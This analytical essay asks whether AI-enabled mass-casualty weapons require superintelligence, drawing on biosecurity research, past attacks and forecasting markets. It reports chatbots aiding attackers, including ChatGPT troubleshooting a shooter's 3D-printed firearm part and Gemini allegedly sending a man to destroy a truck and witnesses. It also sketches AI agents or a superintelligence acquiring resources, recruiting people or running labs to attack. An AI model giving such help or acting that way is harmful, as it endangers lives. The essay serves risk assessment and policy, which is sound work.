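# Does mass death from AI-enabled weapons require superintelligence?

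## What the question asks and what would count as an answer

Weapons of mass destruction (WMD) are biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Making or using one takes knowledge, materials and practical skill, and people who study artificial intelligence disagree about how much of this AI can supply. Some think AI will contribute to deaths from WMD only once it far exceeds human ability, a stage called superintelligence, while others think models already released are enough. These general-purpose models, best known as chatbots and sold by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, answer scientific questions, write software and carry out fairly long tasks on their own.

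Governments should take precautions now if present models are enough to help cause mass death, but if AI adds nothing to the danger before superintelligence, they can leave present models alone on this score and prepare for later. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from over 100 experts, records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025. The companies' tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This finding is weak because it is compatible with a great deal of help or almost none, and according to the review, it is unclear whether such tests overstate or understate the risk.

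### Weapons, deaths and levels of AI

The international definition of weapons of mass destruction (WMD) came from the United Nations' Commission for Conventional Armaments (Zaleski, 2011), which in 1948 had to specify which weapons lay outside its remit. The definition, quoted in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (1990), covers atomic explosives, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon of comparable destructive effect.

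The 1948 list sorts weapons by kind, regardless of how many people they kill. A single death from a chemical attack is therefore a WMD death, even though two hundred deaths from a truck bomb would not be. Writers on AI often call the same group CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Some of them add explosives and make it CBRNE, as *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) notes.

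*Uplift* is how much AI raises a person's chance of succeeding at a task, compared with other means available to them, such as search engines, textbooks and knowledgeable friends. A chatbot gives no uplift if it only repeats a textbook the person already owns. Bengio and colleagues define a related term, *marginal risk*, as the extent to which releasing a model adds to the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose. Once a capable model is free to download, releasing a second model of equal ability adds little marginal risk, even if both give beginners substantial uplift.

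How much uplift a person can get depends on their existing training and experience. A *novice* has at most basic scientific training, while an *expert* has professional experience in the relevant field. Much of the difference between them is *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions convey poorly. Bengio and colleagues describe a continuing debate over whether AI mainly makes existing experts more efficient or mainly lets novices do what they otherwise could not.

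*AI-enabled deaths* are deaths from an attack that would not have happened, or would have killed fewer people, if the attacker had not had AI. An attack that would have killed ten people anyway, but kills fifty because AI improved the weapon, qualifies because of the other forty deaths. AI need not be the main cause or provide any technical help, which is what "uplift" ordinarily means. If a chatbot persuaded a skilled chemist to attempt an attack that he would never otherwise have attempted, the deaths would be AI-enabled.

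*AGI*, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive work, though definitions vary between surveys. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) calls AGI the forerunner to superintelligence. That is the usual view, but nobody knows how much time would separate the two.

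Superintelligence requires an AI to outperform humans in "nearly all" areas. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Axios that models were "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities", which falls short of that. Bengio and colleagues call present performance "jagged" because leading systems have reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but still fail at some seemingly simple tasks. *Biological design tools* show the gap more clearly. These are specialised AI models that predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological structures. Such a tool could outperform every living biologist at its one task without being AGI, let alone superintelligence, because it can do nothing else.

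### Three claims and what would refute them

The *strict precondition view* is the claim that no AI-enabled WMD deaths will occur without superintelligence, however good the models become and however many people use them. A single attack with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon would refute it if the attacker had AI that fell short of superintelligence and at least one person died who would have lived if the attacker had not had AI. The attacker could be a novice, an expert or a government, and the AI could be a chatbot or a biological design tool.

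Superhuman skill in one field is a much lower capability threshold than superintelligence, so a defender of the strict view who responded to such an event by calling the model "superintelligent at biology" would be abandoning the claim. The defender could instead restrict the claim to attacks that kill thousands or millions, but that would be a different claim, though a more plausible one.

An experiment cannot refute the strict view as an attack could, because the view is a prediction about deaths. Suppose a careful trial found that novices with a chatbot succeeded at a dangerous laboratory skill far more often than novices without one. That result would still undermine the usual reason for holding the view, which is the belief that lesser AI cannot supply what attackers lack. Anyone who held the view for that reason ought to give it up.

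The *capability-threshold view* is the claim that serious uplift begins only above some level of AI capability, which may be at or below superintelligence. It predicts that models below the threshold have little effect and that the effect changes markedly once a model crosses it. The claim is informative only if it specifies which ability marks the threshold. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* gives an example of how to do so. The study asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic, both as a baseline and supposing that large language models (the technology behind chatbots) had gained certain abilities. One of these was matching a top team of virologists on a virology troubleshooting test, which a model could do while remaining well short of superintelligence. The median expert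 estimated a higher risk if models had this ability. However, the experts need not have believed in a threshold, because the question chose that level of ability for them, and some may have thought that risk also rises as models approach it.

If the threshold for serious uplift did lie at superintelligence, the claim would be close to the strict view but not identical to it. Slight uplift from a lesser model could still make an attack succeed that would otherwise have failed, and one successful attack would be enough to cause mass death.

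The *gradual view* is that risk rises with each gain in capability and has no sharp starting point. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* sets out a model of this kind. The model starts with the share of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering who could carry out a dangerous task, estimates how much AI increases that share, and converts the increase into a higher annual probability of a lone attacker causing an epidemic. A small increase in the share gives a small rise in risk. On this view, AI has probably already added to the danger, but too little to show in the record of attacks. This is a weakness of the view as a hypothesis, because the record would look the same for years if AI had added nothing.

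The gradual view contradicts the strict one because it attributes some added risk to AI well below superintelligence. It conflicts less with the threshold view than it seems to. A single would-be attacker may face a real threshold, since he either can or cannot complete the work with a given model's help. But people start with different levels of skill, so they cross that threshold at different points as models improve. Across thousands of people, the number who can complete the work therefore rises smoothly. Someone studying one novice could see a threshold while someone studying a whole population sees a gradual rise, and both could be right. The number would jump visibly only if many people lacked the same thing and a new model suddenly supplied it.

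### Required, or only first

Whether mass death from AI-enabled weapons requires superintelligence is a question about causes, not just about which comes first. If superintelligence is required, any deaths from AI-enabled WMD must come after it. But those deaths could come after superintelligence without requiring it, just as a flood can follow a town's election without depending on it.

Suppose today's models could help a determined attacker build a working chemical or biological weapon, very few people want to do this, and superintelligence arrives within a few years. The first death from an AI-enabled WMD might well come after superintelligence, because the earlier period was short and attackers were scarce. The strict view would still be false, because earlier models could have enabled the same harm.

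The difference affects how to read forecasts. Some forecasting questions about when such deaths will first occur let people answer that they will come only after superintelligence exists. Someone who picks that answer is predicting only the order of events. They may hold the strict view, or they may think that present models are dangerous and that superintelligence is close.

Evidence also bears on the two claims differently. A trial that shows strong uplift from a current model would count heavily against the claim that superintelligence is required, but would only slightly change the odds that it comes first. News that superintelligence is nearer than people thought would make it more likely to come first, but would not bear on whether it is required. An AI-enabled WMD death next month would refute both claims. Ten years without one would settle neither, because weak models, good safeguards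 and a shortage of attackers would explain its absence about equally well.

On Manifold, a website where users write forecasting questions and bet on the answers, the question *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* covered deaths on that scale within three months. One commenter thought that in most such cases AI would kill everyone. He thought the likeliest way for it to kill only about half a billion people was for somebody to use "non-superintelligent AI to build a pandemic", and he asked, "Would that even count?" The comment is presumably by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer well known for arguing that superintelligence would end humanity, since the reply beneath it addresses him. A person can evidently fear superintelligence above all else without believing that mass death from AI requires it.

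### Facts from any manual, and the attacks of 2025 and 2026

Whether an attack counts as AI-enabled depends on whether it can be attributed to AI. This is most often hard to judge when the attacker asked a chatbot for facts he could have found in any manual. Such cases have occurred, though the ones for which police or reporters have published details involved guns and ordinary explosives.

On New Year's Day 2025 a vehicle exploded outside a hotel in Las Vegas, injuring seven people. The suspect, a serving soldier named Matthew Livelsberger, shot himself just before the blast, and nobody else died. The sheriff said Livelsberger had used ChatGPT to gather information for the plot, and TRT World's *Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion suspect used ChatGPT to plan blast* reports that some of his questions were about explosives. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, replied that its systems provide publicly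 available information and warn against harmful activity, according to The Media Line's *Las Vegas Cybertruck Explosion Linked to Suspect’s Use of ChatGPT*.

The case shows that a man planning violence asked a chatbot for technical information, but not that he needed it. Officials did not disclose the chatbot's answers, and as a soldier, he may already have known some of the information or where to find it. On the evidence police released, the uplift could have been considerable or nil. The case also does not count as the refuting event, because it involved no biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon and no victim died.

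Four months later, a car bomb damaged a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing the bomber and injuring four other people. According to NBC Los Angeles' *FBI says Palm Springs bombing suspects used AI chat program* (2025), federal authorities said that records from an AI chat program showed him researching explosives. They also arrested a second man on suspicion of helping to supply large amounts of chemicals, which a chatbot could not have done. The FBI's account doesn't establish whether the bombing could have happened without the chatbot or without the second man's alleged help.

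Prosecutors have since taken up the argument over manuals. In April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over the shooting at Florida State University a year earlier, in which two people died. The accused man has pleaded not guilty. Uthmeier said that ChatGPT had given the gunman significant advice on weapons, timing and place, and that if it were a person it would face a charge as "a principal in first-degree murder". OpenAI replied that the chatbot had given factual responses with "information that could be found broadly across public sources" (Gold, 2026, *Florida attorney general launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT maker OpenAI*).

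OpenAI's reply is a claim about uplift, and it is a good one as far as single facts go. If the gunman would have found the same facts in ten minutes with a search engine, the chatbot changed nothing. But uplift concerns a particular person's ability to find a fact, understand it and fit it to his plan, and he may be unable to do that even when the fact is public. A single attack cannot settle whether there was uplift, because nobody can rerun the attack without the chatbot.

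A chatbot can also provide help that goes beyond facts. In February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people at home and at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026), which draws on her chat history, describes an exchange about a home-made firearm part that kept failing. ChatGPT explained the likely fault and offered to work out a remedy. Such troubleshooting, which a manual does not provide, is closer to what a novice would want from an expert, and it makes a better case for uplift than a list of facts does. It is unknown whether this help affected the number of deaths. A leading threat assessment practitioner interviewed in Mother Jones' *The chilling role of ChatGPT in mass shootings and other violence* (2026) cautioned that individual cases do not prove that the technology alone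 can cause violence, since a shooter's motives usually have several sources.

An attack could refute the strict view without anyone recognising it, because the evidence of AI's part may be on a company's servers, or on the attacker's own computer if the model was downloaded. In Van Rootselaar's case, OpenAI had closed one of her accounts eight months before the attack without telling the police, and it found a second only after the authorities had identified her.

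Counts of such cases are growing, and they vary with the test used. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026) identifies at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. The Global Network on Extremism and Technology counted at least five cases worldwide in which lone extremists consulted chatbots before attacks, according to The New Republic's *How AI Chatbots Are Supercharging Digital Radicalization*. The AI incident monitor at the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, uses a looser standard. Its partly machine-written entry *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons* (2026) calls AI's role "pivotal" because AI provided information that facilitated harm. By that standard the manual would be pivotal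 too. All of these tallies measure use, and none measures how many victims would have lived if the attackers had not had chatbots.

AI can even harm the people using it. Antonia Jülich of Cambridge University interviewed former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram about their use of chatbots. In one of their accounts, retold by The Decoder, a faction used AI to copy a motorcycle stunt from a film, and eighteen of its fighters died in training. Jülich found that the group's use of AI "remains conventional", though some of the men said the group had considered mass-casualty weapons.

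### Bombs, state laboratories and attacks without an attacker

Under U.S. law, an ordinary bomb can be a weapon of mass destruction. Section 2332a of title 18 of the U.S. Code applies the term to toxic chemicals, biological agents and dangerous radiation, much as the United Nations does, but it also covers "any destructive device", which includes bombs. CBS News' *Brian Cole Jr., D.C. pipe bomb suspect, hit with 2 new charges* reports that prosecutors charged Cole with attempting to use weapons of mass destruction. They accuse him of planting pipe bombs in Washington on the eve of the Capitol riot of January 2021. The bombs never went off, and the reported case doesn't involve AI.

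Under the American definition, the strict view would depend on whether a chatbot had ever made an ordinary bombing kill one more person. AI could easily meet that test, but doing so would show little about pandemics or nerve agents. The 1948 definition suits the dispute better because the strict view is about weapons that are hard to build. A headline about a "WMD plot" involving a chatbot may refer to a pipe bomb, in which case the plot would not count against the strict view.

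A state laboratory poses the opposite problem, because the weapon clearly qualifies but AI's role is doubtful. Scientists in a government's existing biological weapons programme might start using AI to read papers and analyse data, and the government might later use the weapon they produce. If the programme would have produced the same weapon without AI, and the government would have used it in the same way, none of the deaths is AI-enabled, however much AI the staff used. If AI made the weapon more lethal, the attack qualifies because of the additional deaths. The case is harder to judge if AI only made the programme faster. Finishing three years early may allow an attack that a change of government would otherwise have prevented, or it may only bring forward deaths that would have happened anyway. Outsiders would rarely have the records to tell which, and the government would have strong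 reasons to hide them.

An AI agent (a system that takes actions by itself in pursuit of a goal) might also carry out an attack that no human wanted. Chin classifies CBRN risk as intentional misuse by humans and puts AI systems that escape control under separate headings. The definition of AI-enabled deaths isn't limited to human misuse. If an agent released a toxic chemical and people died, the deaths would count, because the attack would not have happened without AI. They would refute the strict view only if the agent was not superintelligent. The strict view covers attacks by humans as well as by agents, but many people who find it natural probably have agents in mind, since an AI that plans and carries out a mass killing alone, against human resistance, needs far more ability than one that answers a human attacker's questions.

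A chatbot that recruits a person to carry out an attack falls between a human attacker who uses a chatbot and an AI agent that acts without a human. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old man from Florida, killed himself in 2025. His family's lawsuit, which The New Republic describes, alleges that Google's Gemini chatbot had persuaded him that he was at the centre of a conspiracy and had sent him to Miami International Airport to destroy a truck and any witnesses. No truck came, and he attacked nobody. Google says the conversations were part of a lengthy role-play. If the family's account is true, the attempt was AI-enabled in the fullest sense, because there would have been no plan without the chatbot, even though it taught him no skill.

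### How market authors have drawn the line

Anyone who writes a forecasting question about AI and deaths has to decide in advance which deaths count as AI-enabled, because the resolution rules determine which bets pay out. Question writers on Manifold have tried several tests, which give different results. If a science graduate used a chatbot as a tutor for months and then killed 2,000 people with a biological weapon that he could not have made alone, the deaths would be AI-enabled by the counterfactual test.

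Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* also began with a counterfactual rule, that the incident would not have happened without AI. Under a later clarification, an event qualifies if a human merely tells an AI to cause a disaster and leaves the planning to it, but not if the AI serves only as a research assistant. The graduate's attack would therefore not count, although his chatbot was indispensable. Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage caused by AI*, copied from a question by the researcher Nicholas Carlini, goes by legal or moral fault. An engineer who checks and signs off an AI's bridge design is to blame if the bridge falls, and presumably the graduate would be to blame for his attack. Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths* requires that the AI's actions surprise its operators,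 which excludes nearly every attack that a human plans.

Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* might or might not count the graduate's case. It accepts misuse of an AI system if the AI was "a primary cause" and played a direct part in the chain of operations. Its rules require one incident or a clearly linked chain of incidents, but the market's creator later told a user that deaths from self-driving cars could add up to the total over several years. On Manifold's *Will there be more than 1 year of more than 100 attributable "agentic" deaths*, a commenter asked what "agentic" meant and whether medical errors would count. The price in any of these markets is a poor guide to the chance of AI-enabled WMD deaths, because most of the rules exclude the case in which a human attacker gets decisive help from AI, and some include traffic accidents.

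Other questions ask about capability instead of deaths. Manifold's *AI system exists that has significant CBRN risk* requires that a model make non-experts significantly better at dangerous tasks, beyond what a "somewhat better search engine" would do, and relies mainly on the laboratories' own reports. Manifold's *Will AI provide significant uplift to CBRN threat creation* can resolve on an official statement that AI has materially lowered the barriers for non-experts. Either could resolve yes without any deaths, which would weaken the case for the strict view without contradicting its prediction.

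Epidemics pose a further problem because investigators may never learn who or what started one. In a question about biological disasters caused by human bioengineering, the RAND Forecasting Initiative accepts that the findings may not be conclusive and asks only whether reputable sources think such an origin "highly likely". Determining how much AI contributed would add more uncertainty. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* avoids this problem by asking about any human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people, whether or not the culprit used AI. It then estimates AI's contribution from the difference between forecasts with and without more capable models. This method cannot establish whether AI enabled a particular outbreak, but it yields an estimate of AI's effect even if nobody identifies the attacker.

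## The argument that serious help requires superintelligence

The usual case for the strict precondition view rests on how hard weapons of mass destruction are to make and use. It has four premises:

1. Written knowledge is not the main barrier to a weapon that could kill large numbers of people.
2. The main barriers are tacit knowledge, materials, equipment, organisation and delivery.
3. AI below superintelligence does not remove these barriers.
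4. Superintelligence would remove them.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, is the best-known defender of the first three premises, and she made much of her case before chatbots existed. In *Barriers to bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) drew on the former American and Soviet programmes to argue that a state can gather all the relevant information and expertise and still fail to produce a weapon. None of her work supports the fourth premise, and some of it is evidence against that premise.

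She also holds that knowledge is the chief obstacle to a biological weapon, but by knowledge she means the practical skill that written instructions leave out. This doesn't contradict the first premise. Even a very good answer from a chatbot is a written instruction, so the argument depends on how far written instructions can take someone.

### Instructions and skill

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and a colleague interviewed people who had worked on biological weapons in the United States and the Soviet Union, from technicians to managers. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she recalls asking a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could produce an anthrax weapon. He thought it would be easy. But when she asked him to go through the work stage by stage, he kept thinking of other things the group would have to know, and he eventually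 admitted that it was not so simple. Veterans of the American program changed their minds in the same way.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's best evidence is the Soviet anthrax weapon. Her paper, *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, describes how a Russian institute designed the weapon and sent detailed protocols and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The factory still took five years to produce it. Its staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until some of the designers came to work with them, and adapting the process to the site took three years of further testing. The resulting weapon differed from the original.

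The factory is one of the best historical tests of the first premise, because it had the designers' own instructions, a professional staff and a superpower's funding. However, it was trying to mass-produce a military weapon. A group that wanted to kill fifty people could settle for something much cruder, so five years is a poor estimate of how long every attacker would need.

The same difficulty occurs in harmless research. During the Cold War, Soviet scientists reported measurements of sapphire so good that Western colleagues suspected them of lying. After the Soviet Union collapsed, one of them visited a British laboratory and demonstrated the method, which depended on how he greased a thread. Even after watching him, the British team needed about a year to match his results.

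Some skill passes between people without either of them noticing, so it never gets written down. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* describes part of it as muscle memory and sense memory that scientists acquire from mentors. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that some knowledge belongs to a team. Each member holds only a piece of it, and it tends to disappear when the team splits up. Other knowledge is in an organisation's working habits. If she is right, a lone attacker with a perfect tutor would still lack knowledge that no single person has ever had.

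The first premise is weaker for chemical weapons. Richard Danzig, a former U.S. Navy Secretary, led a study of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried both biological and chemical weapons. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes him as saying that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas with chemical weapons, "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe". An AI that supplied or corrected a recipe could therefore make a difference to a trained chemist.

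Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer for *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history. She thinks this makes it very hard to say whether a lack of knowledge or something else has held attackers back. Perhaps hardly anyone with the skill wants to carry out an attack.

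### Aum Shinrikyo, the anthrax letters and the Rajneeshee poisonings

Aum Shinrikyo had more people and money than any other terrorist group known to have tried to make biological weapons. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* reports that the group had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, and Olson's *Aum Shinrikyo* (1999) reports that one of its leaders put its net worth at about $1.5 billion. The group was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor.

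Between 1990 and 1995 the cult tried several times to spread botulinum toxin or anthrax in and around Tokyo, but as far as anyone knows, it harmed nobody. One member reportedly slipped into a tank of supposed toxin and nearly drowned, but he did not fall ill. The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that Americans had exaggerated the threat of biological terrorism to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

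Bleek thinks the cult probably never obtained a harmful strain of either bacterium. If it had, it would have struggled to grow the bacteria, its members would almost certainly have exposed themselves, and its crude methods of release would have sickened few others. The programme's head had trained on viruses and lacked practical skill with bacteria. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley goes further and says the team had no usable expertise at all. She argues that skill with one agent barely transfers to another, so a group that switches agents after failing with one has to start again.

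Poor organisation also hampered the cult. When police arrested three of its leaders in 1990 over a fraudulent land purchase, the others expected a raid and dismantled their weapons facilities. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* attributes the cult's troubles with complex engineering to fantasy, ideology and capricious leadership. Bleek judges that the cult's bungling mattered as much as the inherent difficulty of the work. These faults were partly peculiar to Aum, and he warns that a later group might be less inept.

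The cult did kill people with chemical weapons. It released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, and seven people soon died. In March 1995 it attacked five trains on the Tokyo subway. Olson counted 12 dead and just under 3,800 injured, and later counts put the deaths at 14. The cult's large sarin plant was out of service at the time because of an accident. The previous autumn, the cult had tried and failed to recruit Russian chemical weapons engineers to help restart it.

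Poor delivery probably saved many lives in Tokyo. Transformer reports that the cult's original planned release could have killed hundreds of people, and potentially thousands. David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that the attackers had not worked out where or how to release the sarin.

That failure was at least partly one of planning, which is mental work. Jasper Götting, a researcher at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, notes that the operational side of an attack is less well understood than the laboratory side, which most tests of AI models focus on. Nobody knows whether a present-day model would have improved the cult's plan. If it had, the additional deaths would have been AI-enabled, even if the model had not helped with the laboratory work.

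Unlike Aum's anthrax, the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States and sickened 17. The Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army researcher, had acted alone. He died in 2008 in an apparent suicide, and the authorities' report concluded that he would probably have been charged with using a weapon of mass destruction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. closes case on anthrax letters*. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* counts the letters as the only successful bioterrorist attack with a highly dangerous pathogen in that period.

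If Ivins was responsible, the case fits the second premise well, because he would have succeeded where a rich cult had failed by already having the training and professional access to the material. But the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reports that the scientific evidence could not by itself establish where the anthrax came from. Arab News quotes the review committee as reaching "no significant conclusions regarding the skill set of the perpetrator", since experts' estimates of the preparation time ran from two days to several months. The FBI replied that the whole investigation, not the science alone, had decided the case, as CIDRAP's *NRC* reports. Citing the letters as proof that only a master could do this therefore depends on the identification of Ivins, because the spores did not establish how skilled their maker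 was.

In 1984 the Rajneeshees, a religious commune in Oregon, used limited resources to contaminate food at ten restaurants with salmonella, hoping to keep voters at home during a county election. The attack killed nobody but made 751 people ill, according to Turner, Marinconz and Shimp's *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* (2025). Only a few of the commune's roughly 2,500 permanent residents knew of the plot. Other members suspected that the nurse who ran the work owed her position to loyalty rather than ability, the kind of appointment that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley blames for ruining secret programmes in Iraq and South Africa.

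The commune managed its attack because the task was easy. It chose a common cause of food poisoning and wanted people sick for a few days. The attack shows that amateurs can carry out biological terrorism, but it is weak evidence that they could kill on a large scale, because the barriers depend on what the attacker is trying to do.

Aum's two sarin attacks and the anthrax letters together killed about 26 people, and none of the attackers had help from AI. States have killed far more. Turner and colleagues describe Japan's Unit 731, which employed over 10,000 people and spread disease in China during the Second World War. Casualty estimates range from tens of thousands to 400,000.

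Deaths from weapons of mass destruction therefore require no AI, so the dispute can only be about what AI adds. This makes the strict view harder to defend than it first appears. Its defenders have to claim that lesser AI will never make an attack succeed that would otherwise have failed, or raise the number of victims, even for groups that come as close as Aum did.

### What AI short of superintelligence can and cannot supply

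Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives two reasons for thinking that AI does not remove the barriers. First, users without training cannot tell whether a model's advice is right, and experiments have found critical errors in the protocols that models write. Second, even error-free advice is only written instruction, which does not give users practical skill or account for the local water, equipment and supplies, any of which can spoil an experiment.

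New tools can even add to the difficulty, because they fail in new ways that take experience to diagnose. George Mason University (2024) extends this point to AI in its summary of her views. She compares the situation to that of Iraq and Libya, which both bought uranium enrichment equipment. Inspectors later found it still in its crates, because neither country had anyone who knew how to use it.

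Manheim made a similar argument in an online discussion. He said that making a biological weapon is very hard and that making one much worse than past diseases is harder still. He argued that most of the narrow AI he expects before AGI would not plausibly help with what he calls the critical path, meaning the hard steps that determine whether the work succeeds.

Manheim denied that the misuse of biology threatens humanity's existence in the near term, which is a narrower claim than the strict view it is often taken to support. He accepted that sophisticated attackers might use narrow or nearly human-level AI to raise the risk of an attack significantly, though he thought there were few such attackers. An AI-enabled attack that killed 10,000 people would refute the strict view but would be consistent with his position.

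He has also sounded less sure recently. In 2026 Transformer asked him about a custom-made, highly lethal pathogen, which experts doubt that anyone can create at present. He replied that he was not sure how far away it was and called this "very, very worrying". He suggested leaving the microbiology of infectious diseases out of models' training data, so he probably thinks models could do harm before they become superintelligent.

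Recent evidence partly supports the third premise. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review of the field, found that AI mainly helps with digital tasks, while physical work remains a substantial barrier. In the only large laboratory trial with novices that it cites, models from mid-2025 did not significantly change how many people completed the tasks.

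Some of what scientists call tacit knowledge may be possible to put into words after all, which would weaken the premise. In spring 2025 SecureBio introduced a test of laboratory troubleshooting, with questions meant to probe hands-on knowledge. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of the expert virologists who took it. Chan and colleagues report scores of 43.8% for the leading model and 22.1% for virologists answering within their own specialities. Götting's explanation is that people call such knowledge tacit because they cannot hold so many scattered facts in mind without years of experience to connect them, whereas a model can.

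Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers that analysts have defined tacit knowledge too narrowly, as a set of laboratory tips that a better tool could write down. She accepts that some of it takes that form but insists that the rest does not. The test cannot show whether she or Götting is right, because it gives the model a written description of a failed experiment, whereas a novice at the bench would first have to notice that something had gone wrong and then describe it accurately. Still, a model that can diagnose a fault from a description removes part of the barrier, and such a model can be far from superintelligent.

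Specialists have been moving toward Götting's view. 80,000 Hours titled part of its interview with Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, "The end of the 'tacit knowledge' barrier." Chan and colleagues cite an analysis arguing that these barriers are overstated and that leading models can accurately guide a user through recreating a live virus. However, the user still has to be able to follow that guidance.

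The third premise also has a logical gap. The premise is that lesser AI does not *remove* the barriers, but the strict view requires that lesser AI not *lower* them enough to matter. A tool that helped with one step out of ten would leave a novice facing the other nine, but it could be decisive for a group that had already dealt with them. In her podcast interview, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley complained that people treat each new technology as if it took the danger from zero to a hundred. She wanted analysts to ask whether the help amounted to nothing, half a percent or ten percent, and she agreed that ten percent would be a lot. She was criticizing exaggeration, and her criticism is consistent with AI adding some risk now.

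The effect of AI help also depends on who receives it. Chan and colleagues argue that lone attackers gain information but remain limited by their skill and by what they can physically do alone, whereas organised groups can pool skills and equipment to put the same information into practice. No trial has measured this. If they are right, experiments with lone novices would miss the attackers for whom modest help matters most.

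### How superintelligence would get past the barriers

The fourth premise gets the least attention, perhaps because it seems obvious that a vastly superior intellect could do whatever it wanted. But if attackers lack skilled hands, scarce materials and a team that works well together, as the first two premises imply, a cleverer adviser may help them almost as little as a moderately clever one. The staff at Stepnogorsk had advice from the people who had designed the weapon, and they still spent years on testing.

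The argument works only if superintelligence, and nothing less capable, could overcome the barriers. The more its defenders insist that the barriers are physical, the less reason they have to think superintelligence would overcome them. If they concede that a machine could do so by ordinary means, they have to explain why a less capable machine couldn't use the same means.

Manheim answers that a superintelligence could amass effectively unlimited resources, after which the choice of weapon would hardly matter. This is plausible for an AI that acts for itself and already controls money, factories and people. But it does not follow that a human attacker would need such a system, and the argument leaves open how the AI would act in the physical world. The likely ways are robotic laboratories, recruiting people, and weapons simple enough for anyone to make.

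Robotic laboratories are the most developed of the three, and AI systems well short of superintelligence already run parts of them. Chan and colleagues describe Coscientist, which used GPT-4, a model from 2023, to design and carry out chemical reactions on automated equipment. In BioMARS, a more recent system, AI agents write procedures for a two-armed robot, detect errors and grow cells about as well as people do by hand. In three other experiments, a laboratory robot correctly assembled DNA by following instructions written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high.

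All of these were legitimate projects, and each covered a small part of what a weapon would require. Chan and colleagues conclude that automated laboratories only partially close the cycle of designing, building and testing. According to Transformer, cloud laboratories, where robots carry out experiments for remote customers, reduce the need for hands-on skill, but many bioengineering tasks still have too many complex steps to automate fully. An attacker would also have to use someone else's robots without the owner noticing, or buy and maintain his own. Laboratory robots also wouldn't help with delivery, which was where Aum's sarin attack fell short.

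The remaining obstacles are mostly matters of engineering, standard methods and cost. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-Enabled Biological Threats* states that AI may erode the barrier of tacit knowledge as biotechnology becomes more automated and standardised, even if the risks it brings are not transformative. Vogel's *AI and Bio Threat Assessments* notes that cloud laboratories run with AI have been named as a possible future concern. Superintelligence would presumably speed up this progress, but competent automation could overcome the remaining obstacles without it.

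Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would probably reject both routes. When her interviewer imagined a device that could look at a dish of cells and tell a beginner whether they were healthy, she doubted that any technology could capture that skill and thought a human would always have to be involved. If she is right, the fourth premise is false, at least for laboratory work, because superintelligence would need skilled people too. The device would be a narrow image-recognition tool if she is wrong. She may be underestimating such tools, since BioMARS already detects some of its own errors.

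An AI could instead get people to do the work by persuading or paying them. Human leaders have done this many times. Asahara, a former yoga teacher, attracted doctors, scientists and engineers and talked some of them into murder, so the persuasion need not be superhuman. But his cult failed to hire the weapons engineers it wanted and recruited few biologists, even though it was rich and spent as much as $12 million on payoffs to officials in Russia.

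A more persuasive recruiter might have succeeded, and an AI more persuasive than any human could make a real difference here. But superhuman ability in that one field would fall short of superintelligence, and recruitment would not solve the problem of organisation. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that secret programmes keep their staff apart to avoid detection, which prevents them from learning from one another, and every additional recruit is another person who might go to the police.

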